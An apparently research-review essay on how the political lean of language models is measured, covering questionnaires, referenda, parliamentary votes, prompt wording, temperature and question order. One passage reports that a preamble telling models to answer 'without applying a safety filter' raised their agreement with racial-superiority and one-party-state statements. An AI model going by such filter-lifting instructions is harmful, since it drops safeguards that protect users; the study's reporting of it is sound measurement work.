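Reversing the statements shows whether a model is responding to their content. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, using 239 policy statements from seven European countries' voting-advice questionnaires, which help voters find the party closest to their views. For each statement, they wrote paraphrases, a negated version and an opposite version without "not". They gave English translations to six models, including GPT-3.5 and the three sizes of Llama 2.

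They compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the answers always match, 0 if they match no more often than chance, and negative if they match less often than chance. The largest Llama 2 model scored 0.89 on paraphrases, about the same as the 0.90 scored by six students who answered a sample of the statements. On negated statements, where a consistent respondent should switch sides, the students scored −0.69 and the best models only −0.36. The smallest models scored about −0.1, which is close to chance.

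A habit of agreeing with statements could create a false left lean, because left-wing and centrist parties agreed with more of the statements than right-wing parties did. To check, Ceron and colleagues looked separately at statements that the models rejected, counting only answers that had passed all their consistency tests. The models still matched left-wing parties best. The largest Llama 2 matched them about four times as often as it matched right-wing parties, so its left lean wasn't just a habit of agreeing.

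Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a similar protection into the score itself. Their measure of lean is

lean = ½ [(A_R − D_R) − (A_L − D_L)]

where A_R and D_R are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and A_L and D_L are the same for left-wing statements. The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores ½(1 − 1) = 0. One that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements, disagrees with the other 30%, and splits evenly on right-wing statements scores ½(0 − 0.4) = −0.2.

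Faulborn and colleagues objected mainly to the questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. Its makers have published little about how they developed it, and some of its statements are loaded or irrelevant, including one about astrology. The researchers therefore added political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades to measure attitudes in many countries. They gave 11 models 89 statements from the two sources, each in an original, a reworded and a reversed version, with ten different lead-ins. Three runs of each combination produced 88,110 answers. Nine of the lead-ins let the model write freely, and the researchers trained a smaller model to label the texts. They discarded about a third of the answers because the labelling was too uncertain.

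The chat models still leaned left, but less than the Political Compass Test alone would suggest. GPT-3.5's lean was clearly smaller on the World Values Survey items, and GPT-4 was close to the centre on both. No model was clearly right-wing. GPT-4's central score doesn't necessarily mean its opinions are centrist. Neutral answers count in the total and pull the score towards zero, so a model that usually sets out both sides, but leans left when it takes one, would also score close to the centre.

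The two questionnaires ranked the models fairly similarly by how far left they leaned. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are, was 0.71 for economic statements and 0.6 for cultural ones, which means that roughly 86% and 80% of all pairs of models were in the same order. This similarity would not be expected if the scores were products of each questionnaire alone, so it supports the measurement-error view. But four of the 11 were base models, which mostly scored near zero, and half of all pairs compare a base model with a chat model. Some of the agreement may therefore show only that chat models lean further left than base models.

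With the tenth lead-in, the models had to give a rating from 1 to 5. For eight of the 11 models, the lean measured from these ratings was very different from the average across the other lead-ins, but the direction of the difference varied. A Falcon chat model looked further right when it gave ratings, and a Llama 2 chat model looked further left. So researchers can't correct for forced choice by subtracting a fixed leftward bias.

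Some answers that seem to conflict between questionnaires may be consistent. Faulborn and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. They attribute this to framing, and they may be right, but many people hold both views.

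### Left on some issues and right on others

Changing a test's format usually means changing its questions, so two tests can disagree because they cover different issues. Ceron and colleagues sorted their statements into eight policy areas to see how much this mattered for models of that period. The larger models supported an expanded welfare state, a liberal society and, somewhat less uniformly, environmental protection, which all fit a left-wing programme. But they also supported law and order, and moderately supported free-market economic policy. They took no consistent position on migration, and most took none on foreign policy.

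The researchers distinguish a political bias, which requires only a reliable preference on particular policies, from a political worldview, which also requires those preferences to be consistent with each other. They conclude that the larger models had biases but no consistent worldview.

The lean of newer models also varies by issue. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, later updated with models from 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked models 46 questions from a large US election survey. They told each model to answer as an American voter, although dropping that instruction left most answers unchanged. They placed each model on a scale for each issue, with the average strong Democrat at 0, the average strong Republican at 1 and the median voter at about 0.3.

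About half of the models' positions on particular issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat. Most of these were on healthcare, public spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Among eight models the researchers examined more closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate.

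Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models which look moderate overall often hold strongly partisan positions that cancel out. That describes Mistral Large well, but it can't describe many models on this survey, because only about 3% of the positions were to the right of the average strong Republican. Most models leaned left, strongly on some issues and weakly on others. For these models, "my answers lean left" is a fair summary, though it leaves out a lot of detail. The same summary would be wrong about Mistral Large's answers on policing.

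### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referenda

Recent models lean left on many questionnaires, including all three that Törnberg and Schimmel used. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked whether this lean carries over to actual political decisions. Switzerland is a convenient place to test this because most members of parliament have answered Smartvote, a detailed policy questionnaire that voters can also fill in. The country also holds national referenda several times a year, and the parties publish recommendations on them.

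Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire and compared their answers on 67 questions with those of 184 members of the Swiss lower house. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler then asked nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

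On the referenda, most of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party. The correlation between how far right a party is and how often a model agrees with it averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda, and it was higher on the referenda for all eight models. A value of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from the leftmost party to the rightmost. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referenda.

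Barmettler also tested whether the models furthest left on the questionnaire voted furthest left on the referenda, and found a weak negative correlation (−0.25). With only eight models, that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6. The models' Smartvote positions also varied less than those of the members of most individual Swiss parties, so small measurement errors could easily change their order. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the questionnaire predicts votes.

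Two models mostly voted no, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 referenda and Mistral Large on 8, while the others each voted yes on roughly half. Yes was the progressive answer in 23 of the referenda and the conservative answer in 17. Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral on 78% and 88%. Barmettler calls this tendency aversion to change.

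Like a habit of agreeing, a habit of voting no can look like a political lean. A model that always votes no agrees with each party as often as that party recommends a no. According to Barmettler, left-wing parties recommend change especially often, so such a model will look closer to the centre-right without responding to the content of any proposal. Grok and Mistral's move towards the centre is therefore weak evidence of centrist politics. The habit can't explain the results of the other six models, which voted yes about as often as no.

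### How far to trust the Swiss result

The answer scale might explain the result, since Smartvote has four options and a referendum has two. Barmettler argues that reducing four options to two would lower agreement with every party but wouldn't reverse which parties a model agrees with most. This is plausible, and the formula used for Smartvote may have slightly favoured centrist parties, which works against the finding. Converting the Smartvote answers to yes or no and recalculating agreement would be an easy way to check Barmettler's argument.

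Background and counterarguments are also unlikely to explain why the models moved away from left-wing positions on the referendums. The main referendum test gave only a short official summary, while the Smartvote questions came with arguments for and against. Adding the background and then the arguments to the referendum test left 81–96% of the votes unchanged.

This also makes Barmettler's preferred explanation less convincing, which is that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but back away from them when a concrete proposal has visible drawbacks. The questionnaire prompts included the case against each policy, while the main referendum prompts didn't. The questionnaire is also fairly concrete, with questions such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Because the two tests cover different policies, the mix of issues could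 explain part of the gap. Even on Smartvote, the models showed no significant left lean on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and media.

The biggest problem may be memorisation. GPT-5.4's votes matched the real result in 47 of the 48 referenda (97.9%). Barmettler accepts that the model may have learned the results from its training data but says that this couldn't explain the shift between parties. That seems mistaken, because a model that repeats the real results agrees with each party about as often as that party was on the winning side, and in Switzerland's consensus politics that tends to favour parties near the centre. A model could therefore look centrist because it had memorised the results.

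Barmettler compared referenda from before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in how often the model's votes matched the results. But only two models were reported in detail, Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and each had only eight later referenda. Command A matched the result in 80% of the earlier referenda and 75% of the later ones, and Llama in 75% and 62.5%. Eight referenda are too few to rule out much, and these figures don't cover GPT-5.4. Some models' votes also changed with the language of the question, which memory of the results alone would not predict.

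The Swiss study is still good evidence that a left-wing questionnaire score doesn't guarantee left-wing votes. It is much weaker evidence about why, or about whether the models that lean furthest left on questionnaires also lean furthest left elsewhere.

### Motions in three parliaments

Concrete proposals do not seem to move models towards the centre consistently. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed each motion's persuasive preamble and kept only the proposal. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones.

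The researchers also placed the models on the scales that political scientists use to rate European parties. They fitted a formula that predicts experts' ratings of each party from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Netherlands, the models were around the centre-left on economics but much less progressive than the Dutch left on cultural questions. In Norway they were closer to the core of the left, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre.

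These tendencies held for all the models when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt in five ways for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". Small models changed some of their individual votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. Averaging over thousands of motions, as one should on the measurement-error view, kept the overall result stable despite these changes.

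Averaging only worked against changes of that kind, though. The researchers also told the models which party had proposed each motion, attributing the same motion to different parties, and measured how many percentage points support changed compared with naming no party. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became noticeably less supportive when the motion supposedly came from a right-wing party. Averaging wouldn't remove such a consistent effect, which looks more like a stable disposition to react to which party proposed a motion.

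The parliamentary study contradicts the idea that models lean left only on abstract statements, but it can't overturn the Swiss result. Most of its models are small, all are old by late-2026 standards, and none was tested on the Swiss referenda. A non-binding motion for government action is also different from a law. And left-wing opposition parties may vote for more motions than governing parties do, so a model that tended to vote "for" would seem to agree with them. Comparing the models with a hypothetical one that always votes "for", as Ceron and colleagues did with an always-agreeing model, would show how much this matters.

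### American bills, court cases and real conversations

In the most direct comparison of formats, Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models the voter survey and also had them vote on 1,221 bills as if they were members of Congress and on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as if they were justices. On the survey, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. On bills, the models were spread across almost the whole gap between the two parties. On court cases, all of them were to the left of the moderate conservative justices, but most agreed about equally often with justices appointed by each party.

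The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. This comparison covers many more models than the Swiss study, so it is better evidence that a single score can't predict how far a model will lean on every kind of task, although these two reversals don't show how similar the rankings are overall.

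The models' answers were also less one-sided on court cases than on the survey. If a model takes one side on a share p of questions and each answer counts as +1 or −1, the variance of its answers is 4p(1 − p). The average variance on the survey was 0.60, which corresponds to taking one side about 82% of the time. The typical variance on court cases was 0.99, which corresponds to roughly 55%. Aldahoul and colleagues also describe the votes on bills as close to an even split, but the variance they report, 0.66, corresponds to taking one side about 79% of the time.

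The text of a bill or a case may often not reveal which side is conservative. If so, the lean may be weaker in these decisions for that reason, and the change from giving opinions to deciding may have little to do with it. A model that reliably favours the left-wing side when it can identify one would look moderate if most of the cases were technical disputes. The same could be true of some referenda. A study could test this by rating how obviously partisan each proposal is.

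Most people don't use chat assistants to answer questionnaires or cast votes. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore took 1,019 political conversations between real users and older versions of ChatGPT, and sent the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models labelled each reply liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. Depending on the model, 64% to 80% of replies were judged neutral. Among the rest, liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones, by 17.6% to 2.8% of all replies for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29.6% to 6.0% for Mistral Large 3. Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest gap, with 20.4% liberal and 13.4% conservative.

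The judges agreed with each other only modestly and may have leans of their own, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the overall pattern fits the finding that GPT-4 was close to the centre in free text. A model can pick left-wing answers to most survey questions, stay neutral in most conversations, and still lean left in the conversations where it takes a side.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of response patterns that depend on its role and instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology. This is close to the dispositional view, which their data support better than the artefact view because the lean is usually in the same direction even when its size changes a lot.

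### What result would decide it

No existing study has tested the same large group of recent models on the same proposals across ratings, essays, ordinary user questions and votes. The studies that change the format the most also change the issues, and often the model's role. A decisive experiment would use a few hundred proposals, each with a reversed version to detect a habit of agreeing or voting no regardless of content. It would exclude referenda and bills whose outcomes the models could remember. It would also need models that differ substantially in their lean, because a ranking of eight nearly tied models reveals little.

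The key result would be how well the lean in one format predicts the lean in another, after allowing for measurement error. If two tests have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the correlation one should expect to observe is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁R₂)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only 0.5. A correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant with eight models, but only about 0.3 with 40.

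A corrected correlation near 1 would support the measurement-error view, but the order swaps among the American tests make such a correlation unlikely, at least for the size of the lean. If the correlation is low, the dispositional view predicts that each model's differences between formats will reappear with a new set of proposals. If they don't, a model's questionnaire score is almost useless for predicting what it will write or how it will vote.

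## How far paraphrase, question order and answer layout move the result

Two tests with the same format and the same statements can still differ in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the answers, and which answer and which statement come first. None of these choices has political content. If they change the measured lean a lot, a single run of a questionnaire can't show whether a self-report is accurate. Whether more runs would help depends on where the variation comes from.

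### Two sources of variation

Debevc and colleagues divide the variation in a model's score using the law of total variance. If C is the score on one axis and s is the version of the prompt, then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the variance of the score under a fixed prompt, averaged over all prompts. It comes from randomness in the model's choice of answers. The second term is the variance between the prompts' average scores, which is prompt sensitivity.

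Suppose a model's mean scores on four prompts are −4, −3, −2 and +1, and its scores on each prompt have a variance of 1. The overall mean is −2, so the variance between prompts is (2² + 1² + 0² + 3²)/4 = 3.5. The total variance is 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, and 78% of it comes from the choice of prompt.

A researcher who ran only the fourth prompt a hundred times would get an average within about 0.1 points of +1, and would confidently report that the model is slightly right-wing. Spreading the same hundred runs over all four prompts would give an average of about −2. If the four prompts are a random sample of those a researcher could have written, that average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and only new prompts can reduce it much.

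### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

Debevc and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in eight open models, four from Gemma 3 and four from Qwen 3. The models range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers varied the wording of the instruction, an optional preamble, the order of question and options, the answer labels, the layout of the answers and the language. When they gave a model a persona, they also varied the persona's wording.

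With a persona, these choices allow 134,400 combinations. The researchers chose 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample so that every choice on every factor appears many times, and ran the complete 62-statement test with each. They read the model's probabilities for the four answers directly, so their scores contain no noise from sampling answers, and they could calculate how much noise that sampling would have added.

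Language models often choose an answer because of its position in the list or its label, such as "A". To cancel these biases, the researchers averaged results over four layouts: the original, one with the answers in reverse order, one with the labels reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that always picks the first answer, or always picks "A", then scores at the centre of the compass.

Without this precaution, a habit of choosing answers by their place in the list can look like a strong political position. In the original layout, a model that always chose the first answer, "strongly disagree", would score zero on the economic axis but about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. The economic effects cancel because agreement is left-wing on nine statements and right-wing on the other nine. On the social axis, agreement moves the score one way on 31 statements and the other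 way on only 12, which leaves 19 unmatched statements, each worth roughly a quarter of a point.

Reversing the order of the answer options doesn't reveal whether a model chooses "disagree" for every statement, regardless of where that option appears. Detecting this tendency requires statements reworded to mean the opposite, which Ceron et al. and Faulborn et al. used.

In the seven models above 1 billion parameters, the instruction wording, the preamble and the answer layout all had statistically detectable effects on both axes. With 5,400 tests per model, almost any real effect would show up, so the size of the effects matters more. Language was one of the strongest factors and often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Whether the question or the options came first mattered less, and storing the larger models at lower numerical precision mattered least.

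Such shifts are small individually, but they add up. If four independent factors each move a score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, together they move it with a standard deviation of 1 point. That is unlikely to push a model at −5 across zero, but it could easily do so for a model at −1.

One preamble, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this preamble moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 combinations of model and mode, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. On a four-step scale, it raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on average, and with a statement in favour of one-party states by 1.2.

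The preamble also raised agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.2 steps, which suggests that it made the models more likely to agree with any statement. A general increase in agreement would move the social score even if the models' handling of political content hadn't changed. This supports the artefact view for this preamble, although an instruction to accept premises is a much bigger change than a paraphrase.

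### Other tests of paraphrase

Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve early Political Compass papers and found that only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. One 2023 study they describe used six paraphrases of both the prompt and the statements, and found that GPT-3.5 was the most stable model and the much older GPT-2 the least. Röttger and colleagues also report that when researchers negated the statements, GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter but scored much closer to the centre.

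Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that prompt phrasing significantly changed scores, whereas standard generation settings had little effect. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) also changed scores, but politically rich texts did not shift them differently from neutral ones. This weakens the case for treating a change in score as a change in political outlook, because politically neutral training shouldn't change a model's outlook as much as political training does.

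*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models' answers to a direct question on each of 24 issues with their answers under four other kinds of prompt. The position stayed the same under every prompt in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55%. Some of the prompts supplied arguments and others changed the language, so the other 45% does not measure the effect of paraphrase. A user may also want a model to change its position when given a good argument. Still, many positions stayed the same under larger changes than rewording. Stability differed between models, with Mistral's positions changing most.

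### Scores near the centre

Several very different patterns of answers produce a score near the centre of the compass. A model might choose mild answers, strong answers that cancel out, or answers that have nothing to do with the statements. To tell these apart, Debevc and colleagues compared the share of answers that pointed left or in the libertarian direction, for which chance is 50%, with the share that began with "strongly". These are the results without a persona:

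| Model | Left-leaning economic answers | Libertarian social answers | "Strongly" answers on economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% | 67% |

The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre but chose a "strongly" answer 79% of the time, which a moderate would rarely do. Its strong answers were split equally between the two political directions, so they cancelled out.

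The lean becomes more consistent with size in both families. Larger models may be further left, or they may respond more reliably to what the statements mean. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had the same lean as the 27-billion one but answered at random part of the time. Its 56% rate of left-leaning economic answers, compared with 71% for the larger model, would then imply that it responded to the meaning of about 29% of the economic statements, since (56 − 50)/(71 − 50) = 0.29. The second explanation fits another result from the study. Even when instructed to answer as a left-wing libertarian, the smaller model gave left-leaning economic answers only 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the larger one.

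A model that leans left on 71% of the 18 economic statements leans right on about five. Results for each statement, not just the average, are needed to tell whether they are the same five each time. If they are, the model has settled right-wing positions on a few issues, but if they change with the prompt, it is unstable on many. The model's self-report should be different in each case.

The test's weighting adds to the difficulty, because it has few economic statements and each counts for a lot. By the researchers' reconstruction, random answers would give the economic score a variance of 3.91 (a standard deviation of about 2.0 points) and the social score a variance of 1.54 (about 1.2 points). An economic score of −2 on a single answer sheet is therefore weak evidence of a lean, though a social score of −2 is somewhat better evidence.

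When the researchers tried the test on its official website, the coordinates stayed the same whichever answer they gave to the statement that a genuine free market requires restrictions on the ability of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies. The test's zero point is not the position of an average citizen anywhere. As far as the researchers know, nobody has substantially revised the statements or their weights since 2001. If a model described itself as "centrist" because it scored near zero, that description would therefore rest on a convention of the test's makers.

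### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variance within each prompt, but the total variance may not fall. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, and otherwise disagrees. If "agree" counts as +1 and "disagree" as −1, the average answers are +0.1 and −0.1. The variance within each wording is 0.99 and the variance between them is 0.01, for a total of 1. At temperature zero, the model always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second, so the variance within each wording falls to 0, the variance between them rises to 1, and the total is still 1.

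At temperature zero, the same model always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second. The variance within each wording is 0 and the variance between them is 1, so the total is again 1. At either temperature, the model is almost evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing.

Debevc and colleagues found this exchange most clearly in the larger Qwen models, especially on the social axis. At temperature zero, changes in the prompt moved those models' social scores more than their economic scores. The Gemma models changed less, probably because they already put most of their probability on one answer.

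Röttger and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers at temperature zero, where a small change in probabilities can reverse an answer. Some of the 23 statements on which the model both agreed and disagreed may have been near-ties that a new wording reversed in this way. If so, counting reversals exaggerates how much the wording changed the model's underlying probabilities. The probabilities for each answer would settle this, but many commercial models don't provide them.

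### Writing or reasoning before answering

Because people usually let an assistant write before it gives a final answer, Debevc and colleagues ran English versions of the test in which the model wrote a reply and then chose the option that matched it. They also compared Qwen's ordinary mode with its reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a chain of thought before replying.

Reasoning made the results less sensitive to the prompt. In all 24 combinations of model and persona setting compared, the scores covered a smaller area of the compass with reasoning than without it. The area was typically about half as large. The typical standard deviation with reasoning was 56% of the one without it on the social axis and 85% on the economic axis.

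Reasoning also shifted the economic score left by an average of 0.33 points, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.56. The average social shift was 0.20 points in the libertarian direction, but the 8-billion-parameter model moved the other way. A more precise reading of the same lean should have the same average, so the economic shift counts against the measurement-error explanation of the narrower spread. The two modes used slightly different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

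The comparison with direct multiple choice is weaker, because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. On those prompts, ordinary chat scores were about 0.7 points further left and 0.7 points more libertarian, but the uncertainty across models was large enough to include no shift. With reasoning, the differences were 1.9 and 1.5 points. Writing first didn't always stabilise the answers, since the two smallest Gemma models' economic scores varied more in chat than in direct multiple choice.

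Many current assistants reason before they answer, so they may be less sensitive to trivial rewording than most of these results suggest. Their lean could also depend on how much reasoning the user or operator has enabled.

### The order of the questions

Answer order can affect a model's response to a single question, for example if the model tends to pick the first option. A question-order effect occurs when an earlier question, or the model's answer to it, changes a later answer, so reversing the answer options can't remove this effect.

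People show clear question-order effects. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Of those asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. Of those asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

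The share of people who answered differently about the two men was almost the same in both question orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Earlier researchers had predicted this regularity, called the QQ equality, from a mathematical model borrowed from quantum theory, and found that it holds approximately in 72 datasets. Kang proves that it also follows from a much simpler model, in which respondents sometimes repeat their previous answer and otherwise answer the second question afresh. The equality then holds exactly, provided the tendency to repeat is equally strong in both orders.

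If models had a similar regularity, their order effects would be predictable, as the dispositional view requires. Kang looked for this regularity in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new. Kang asked the first question, read the probabilities of the two possible answers, and put each answer into the conversation in turn before asking the second question. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order.

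The model's answers had almost no spread to analyse. For 17 of the 18 pairs, it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer in over half of the measurements. Asking it to respond as a survey participant from the year of the original poll barely helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested that way were still near-deterministic.

The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but some results depended on which letter labelled which answer. Thirteen of the 18 pairs labelled the answers A and B, and Kang ran each of these with both assignments of letters. For four of them, swapping the letters changed whether the equality held. In one pair, the rate at which the two answers differed was 56 points lower in the first question order than in the second under one assignment, and 92 points higher under the other. The average of the two differences is 18 points higher, which is far from either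 result.

In another pair, the combined effect of question order on the two answers was about seven times larger under one assignment of letters than under the other, so an apparent response to the previous question may be partly a response to a label. Kang's pilot shows that a study of question order also has to vary the answer labels, but it used one small model without reasoning, so it can't establish how large models behave.

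### Shuffling a whole list

Kang's pairs isolate the effect of one question on another, but in a full questionnaire an answer can influence dozens of later ones. Röttger and colleagues describe a 2023 study that put the Political Compass statements in 100 random orders and found substantial variation in the results. Variation across shuffled runs can also include sampling noise, and the only way to separate that from the effect of order is to repeat the same order.

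*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) did repeat the order, and used much newer models. Every day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and a Mistral chatbot to rate 40 actions of US presidents from −5 (very harmful to the country in the long term) to +5 (very beneficial). Vasilyev shuffled the list each day and had each chatbot rate it twice in that day's order.

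Two ratings of the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude and Gemini chatbots, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between consecutive days. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the list's new order, because one day's news could hardly change ratings of actions taken months or years earlier. How far an action had moved in the list made little difference, so the order of the whole list seems to matter more than an action's position in it.

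By comparison, different models' ratings of the same action usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Order therefore had a small effect in these models, smaller than chance variation and much smaller than the effect of which chatbot was used. All five chatbots also rated Obama's actions highest on average, followed by Biden's, those from Trump's first term and those from his second.

This is the best evidence here about question order in recent models, but it doesn't measure political lean, because a rating of a president's action mixes values with beliefs about consequences. Each chatbot also rated the entire list in one reply. None of these studies shuffles a political questionnaire on a current flagship model. Evidence on answer layout is just as limited, because the best-controlled study used models of at most 32 billion parameters. Given the trend with size, it is reasonable to expect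 flagship models to be less sensitive than these small ones, but that is an extrapolation.

Vasilyev also found a source of instability that a test of a fixed model can't detect. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave a different date for its knowledge cutoff, and its ratings changed too. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, both settings of Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings. The chat interface showed little or no sign of such changes. A self-report could be accurate one day and inaccurate the next because the company had changed the system behind the product name.

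### The best reply from the measurement-error view

Someone who thinks a model has a single political lean can accept that wording has some effect and argue that differences between models are far larger. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) give the strongest support for this argument in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, 8Values and SapplyValues. Each time, they opened the question with one of the ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues had used on GPT-3.5.

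On the five axes in their main results, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, and differences in wording accounted for 0.4% to 1.7%. None of the wording effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The scores also moved less than GPT-3.5's had. Across the ten wordings, the standard deviation of the Political Compass economic score was between 0.12 and 0.40 points, depending on the model. The largest gap among ten readings is typically about three times their standard deviation, so these models' economic scores probably moved by about 0.4 to 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.5. Six of the seven models averaged at least 2.5 points left of centre, so rewording the opening sentence would almost never have moved them right of centre.

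The high percentages don't depend on Grok 4.1 Fast, the one outlier on economics. Grok averaged +3.0, while the other six models averaged between −2.5 and −6.3, and it accounts for almost three-quarters of the variance between the models. But removing it only lowers the model's share of the economic variance from about 99% to 96%, going by the averages and spreads in the paper's more detailed results.

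The 90% figure doesn't hold for the authority axis of SapplyValues, which the main results leave out. There, the model accounted for 73% of the variance and wording for only 1%, so most of the remainder was either chance or wording effects that differed between models. The study can't separate them because each model took each version of the test only once. If a wording pushed one model left and another right, the calculation would not attribute that to wording. On the five main axes, the unexplained remainder is at most about 8%, so such effects can't have been large there.

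The bigger limitation is that Sakhawat and colleagues changed only one sentence. They kept the same statements, answer format and labels, and the same system prompt, which described a standardised survey for academic research and required exactly one answer. They left the statements alone because rewording a standardised questionnaire can change what it measures. That is a sound reason when comparing models on one test, but it means the result covers a small part of the variation that Debevc and colleagues studied.

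Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in both the wording test and another part of the study, where 26 models took each questionnaire ten times without any of the opening sentences. Its average economic score was −5.3 without them and −6.3 with them, a larger gap than switching between the ten sentences would normally produce. The opening sentences may not be the cause, because the model's scores varied more over ten identical prompts (a standard deviation of 0.72) than over ten different ones (0.23), which suggests that something else changed between the two parts. The paper also shows signs of careless record-keeping, since two of the seven models in the wording test have different names in different places.

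The measurement-error view also predicts that different questionnaires should agree. Sakhawat and colleagues report correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 between the Political Compass economic axis and the economic axes of the other two tests. The p-values suggest that they counted seven models under ten wordings as 70 separate cases, which gives Grok a lot of influence on the result. The correlations are lower when calculated from their published averages for all 26 models, at about 0.7 with 8Values and 0.5 with SapplyValues. The tests still agree to some extent, but the models' rankings could differ considerably between them.

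The labels on the social axes are misleading. The Political Compass social score was almost unrelated to the SapplyValues score for authority (0.03) but strongly related to the SapplyValues score for cultural progressivism (0.72). A model that describes itself as "libertarian" because of its Political Compass score may only be culturally progressive.

### Reliable rankings and uncertain positions

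The share of variance explained by which model is answering depends on how much the models differ, as well as on how much wording moves their scores. Among the seven models, the variance between average economic scores was about 8.4. If wording had moved every model's score with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, several times what most of them showed, differences between models would still have accounted for more than 90% of the variance. A high percentage can therefore occur even when any one model's position is off by a point or more.

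Rankings can also stay the same while every position changes. Suppose three models score −6, −4 and −1 in one format, and a new format moves them all two points to the right, to −4, −2 and +1. The order is the same, but the third model has moved from left of center to right of center. A shift that affects all models equally doesn't matter if the test is only meant to rank them, but it is an error if the test is meant to locate one model.

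Let V be the variance of true leans between models, S the variance of shifts that all models share, and D the variance of shifts that differ between models. The reliability of a ranking is V/(V + D), and the reliability of a position is V/(V + S + D). If V = 4, S = 4 and D = 0.2, the same data give a reliability of 0.95 for the ranking and 0.49 for the position.

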